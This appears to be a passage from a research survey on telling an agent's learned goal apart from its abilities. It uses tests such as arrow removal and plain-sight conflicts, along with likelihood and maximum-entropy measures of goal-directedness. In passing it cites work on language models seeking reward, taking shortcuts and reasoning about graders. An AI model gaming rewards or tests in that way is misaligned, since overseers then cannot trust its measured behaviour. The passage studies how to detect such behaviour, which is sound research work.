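Suppose a fourth policy, D, has the object as its goal but can recognise it only from a few steps away. It can't tell from a distance what is in the rooms, so it relies on the arrow. Without an arrow it guesses, and with a wrong arrow it goes to an empty room. It therefore gets the same scores as policy A, whose goal doesn't involve the object.

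The tester can separate them by putting the object in the doorway of its room, visible from the agent's starting point, while the arrow points to another room.

| Policy | Arrow correct | Arrow removed | Arrow wrong | Arrow wrong, object in plain sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the arrow | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| B: looks for the object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C: follows the arrow, searches if there is none | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
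| D: wants the object, needs the arrow to find it | 100% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The removal test and the plain-sight test together identify all four policies, though no single column does. The removal test shows whether the policy can find the object without help, which B and C can. The plain-sight test shows whether the policy goes to the object when it can see it, which B and D do.

A policy that walks to whatever is nearest would also pass the plain-sight test. To rule this out, the tester can repeat the test with a worthless box in the doorway. D should ignore the box and follow the arrow.

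The navigation robots resemble D, because they failed without position readings, but a policy with good estimates of its position reached the target. The robot that walked past an object it had correctly labelled looks more like A or C. In GoalCycle3D, the closest thing to a plain-sight test is the episode in which the bot switched from the correct order to a wrong one and the agent kept following it.

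Arghal and colleagues avoided the problem by showing their language model the whole grid. They had found that language models, including leading ones, do badly when they can see only part of a grid, and often retrace their steps. In such a grid, a tester cannot easily tell an agent that isn't trying to reach the goal from one that cannot find it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and duplicate hints

A blank instruction or a missing paddle is unfamiliar to the agent. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* warns that setting an input to zero, replacing it with its average, resampling it or adding noise can also give the model unfamiliar input. The test result may then depend on how the model handles nonsense. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes Hooker and colleagues' point that a drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar input or from the loss of useful information.

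A tester can check whether the agent is reacting to the loss of the hint or just to a change in its input by removing something irrelevant of about the same size. If blanking a picture on the wall lowers the four-room agent's score as much as blanking the arrow does, the agent's reaction to the missing arrow is little evidence about its goal. It also helps to remove the arrow in several different ways, because an agent that depends on it should do worse each time.

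Another input may carry the same hint. Suppose a lamp is always lit above the room the arrow points to. A policy that can use either signal still scores 100% when the tester deletes only the arrow, so it looks exactly like policy B. The tester has to remove both signals together.

Shuffling does not solve this problem when two signals always agree in training. If the arrow points to room 2 while the lamp is lit above room 3, the agent faces a combination it never saw in training. Drawing the new arrow only from those that fit the other inputs avoids such combinations, but the lamp completely determines the arrow, so the new arrow is always the same as the old one and the tester learns nothing.

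### Reaching a goal by accident

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident, as Langosco and colleagues did with their invisible coin. They put an invisible object in a maze with a yellow line, and an agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore counted reaching one object before the other 80% of the time as a full preference.

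This changes how to read the results in between. Let $q$ be the share of mazes in which the agent heads for the gem and $p$ the share in which it reaches the gem first. If accidents are equally common for both objects, then

$$p = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{p-0.2}{0.6}.$$

If an agent accidentally reaches the object it isn't heading for first in 20% of mazes, then an agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of mazes is heading for it in 75%. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80% is always heading for it, although the raw figure looks like an occasional preference for the line.

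Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured ability separately from preference, using average episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a randomly moving one needed 96. Neither a randomly moving agent nor a skilled agent that likes both objects equally shows a preference between them, but the random agent's episodes are much longer. The average can still mislead, because an agent that solves most mazes in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could average 200. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this happen.

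### One agent or a way of training agents

Random seeds can decide which goal an agent learns, so a result from one agent may not hold for another trained the same way. If one agent in 512 is an exception, like the one that preferred a white gem to a yellow line, a designer who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of producing at least one exception. A 95% chance would require training about 1,530 agents.

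How many agents to test depends on the claim. A designer who wants to know whether a particular agent is safe to use should test only that agent. A researcher who claims that a training method produces agents with the intended goal needs to test agents trained from many random seeds. An agent that is retrained after passing a test needs to be tested again.

### Agents and devices

So far the tester has judged by eye whether behaviour looks competent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces this judgement with a calculation that compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. One is that the system is a device, which reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules, and the other is that it is an agent, which usually takes the best available action for some goal.

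For a trajectory $\tau$, the two explanations have the likelihoods

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over possible devices $d$. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each one is in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

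$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with four balloons as the possible goals. They defined a device as a table that gives a move for each combination of the square ahead and the last move. When the system went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was far more likely under the device explanation.

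Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. A policy meets the definition if it gets little reward in the new setting but its trajectories are, on average, more likely under the agent explanation. To check the definition, they scripted four kinds of walk in a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns show negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation.

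| Walk | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly distinguished the walk with a wrong goal from the one with a lost ability, but these were scripted walks in a small grid. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

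The calculation would also misclassify policy D. When the arrow is wrong, D walks straight to an empty room, so the calculation would classify it as having the wrong goal. To avoid this mistake, the method must also model what the agent knows about the object's location.

The same likelihoods can show which goal an agent has. In the four-room example, suppose an agent enters the best room for its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 1/30. When the arrow is correct, "reach the object" and "reach the room under the arrow" both give the chosen room a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of such episodes changes the odds between the two goals. When the arrow is wrong and the agent goes to the object, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 1/30, so a single episode multiplies the odds in favor of "reach the object" by 27.

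### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts a policy's behaviour compared with random choice. MEG covers every level of competence, to avoid assuming that agents are perfect. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves that much expected utility, because any less random policy would add assumptions.

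When there is a single choice among $n$ options, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s])}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ the decision and $U$ the utility. The number $\beta$ represents competence. At zero the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect play. Negative values describe a policy that avoids the goal. The measure for an actual policy $\pi$ is

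$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right].$$

With several decisions, the definition adds up the terms for each.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction 80%, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}=0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5\approx0.19.$$

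A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln2$, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Applied to the four rooms, the formula gives the following values. The maximum is $\ln4$, or about 1.39.

| Arrow | A, goal: object | A, goal: room under the arrow | B, goal: object | B, goal: room under the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Random | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
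| Always wrong | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

In training, both policies appear fully directed at both goals. With random arrows, each policy scores above zero for its true goal and zero for the other. The 0.29 in the last row arises because A never enters the object's room when the arrow is always wrong, and a policy that avoids the object predicts this better than chance. MEG counts avoiding a goal as directedness, so a tester also needs to check the sign of $\beta$.

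Policy D scores 0 for the object when there is no arrow, although the object is its goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in general, a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that the goal is absent.

### Goals that predict the same behaviour

Neither measure can separate two goals that predict the same behaviour on the data. If $p(\tau\mid R)=p(\tau\mid R')$, then

$$\frac{\eta(R\mid\tau)}{\eta(R'\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)}{p(\tau\mid R')\,\eta(R')}=\frac{\eta(R)}{\eta(R')},$$

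so the odds between the goals remain what the tester assumed at the start. MEG gives both goals the same value because it compares the same predictions with the same actions. An agent's mistakes sometimes help, since two goals can agree on the best action but differ on which action is second best. They don't help in the four-room training episodes, because there the two goals pay the same for every room.

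Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a simpler measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare how likely a policy is among policies optimised for randomly drawn rewards with how likely it is among random policies. The ratio indicates whether the policy looks optimised for some reward, but not which one, so it can't identify the goal an agent learned either.

A measure can give the wrong goal a higher score than the real one. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an agent received reward anywhere in a strip of squares. The best policy was to go to the nearest squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares explained the agent's behaviour better than the real reward did.

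Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this problem is general, because every goal has more specific versions that fit the same observations. A mouse that wants cheese, for example, may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A tester can still decide between two named goals by putting the agent in a situation where those goals would lead to different actions, but no finite set of situations rules out every more specific goal.

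Even an agent whose goal is known can be unpredictable in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best outcome. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold. Both give correct predictions for each treatment in ordinary patients, but their predictions differ for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper's equations give these rates of good outcomes.

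| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, under the first set | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, under the second set | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives ordinary patients treatment 1 in either case, so watching it doesn't reveal which treatment it would choose for patients who take the drug. Two AIs with the same goal could choose differently for those patients, and a tester who ignored their beliefs might wrongly conclude they had different goals. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observations are enough to rule out a decision. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the observed data.

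Interventions are therefore essential. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by whether they would adapt if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the tester can design the environments. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

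### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first and leaves the conflict test until the tester can interpret it.

1. **Name the goals.** Write down the intended goal, the suspected proxy, and which inputs are instructions to obey. Langosco and colleagues left this open in their maze with a yellow gem and a red line.
2. **Predict the results.** Work out what each candidate policy would do in each planned test, and drop any test in which they would all do the same. BaitBench partly missed this step, because its conflicting instructions could lead an obedient agent and a score-seeking one to the same shortcut.
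3. **Measure the baselines.** Find out how often an agent reaches the target by accident, and how much it suffers from losing an irrelevant input. Arghal and colleagues ran a matching grid without the useless key, but their main results don't give the share of runs in which the model took the same route anyway. Without that figure, the 67.3% of runs in which it picked up the key is hard to interpret.
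4. **Remove the hint and its duplicates.** Use more than one method. Fang and colleagues' removal test used blank instructions, to which one of their models is especially sensitive, as Wulff found.
5. **If the score falls, check the ability.** Supply the information in another form, or train the agent briefly on the intended task. Researchers did this for navigation robots by replacing the position sensor. Langosco and colleagues report no such check for the agents that ignored coins, and Shah and colleagues report none for the agent that followed the bad guide. Whether those agents could have achieved the intended goal is therefore partly a matter of inference.
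6. **Run a conflict test with the target in plain sight.** Record where the agent goes as well as its score. The published Pong results are mostly scores. The systematic test with the bad guide never first showed the agent the correct order.
7. **Test memory and beliefs where they matter.** Withdraw the hint partway through an episode, or give two copies of a language model opposite beliefs. Most experiments with suggested answers put the hint in the prompt instead.
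8. **Repeat the tests on other seeds and other tasks.** Brown and Young trained one agent for each training history, and Yang and colleagues trained one for each cue. The o3 results come from a single reinforcement learning run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model may think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.
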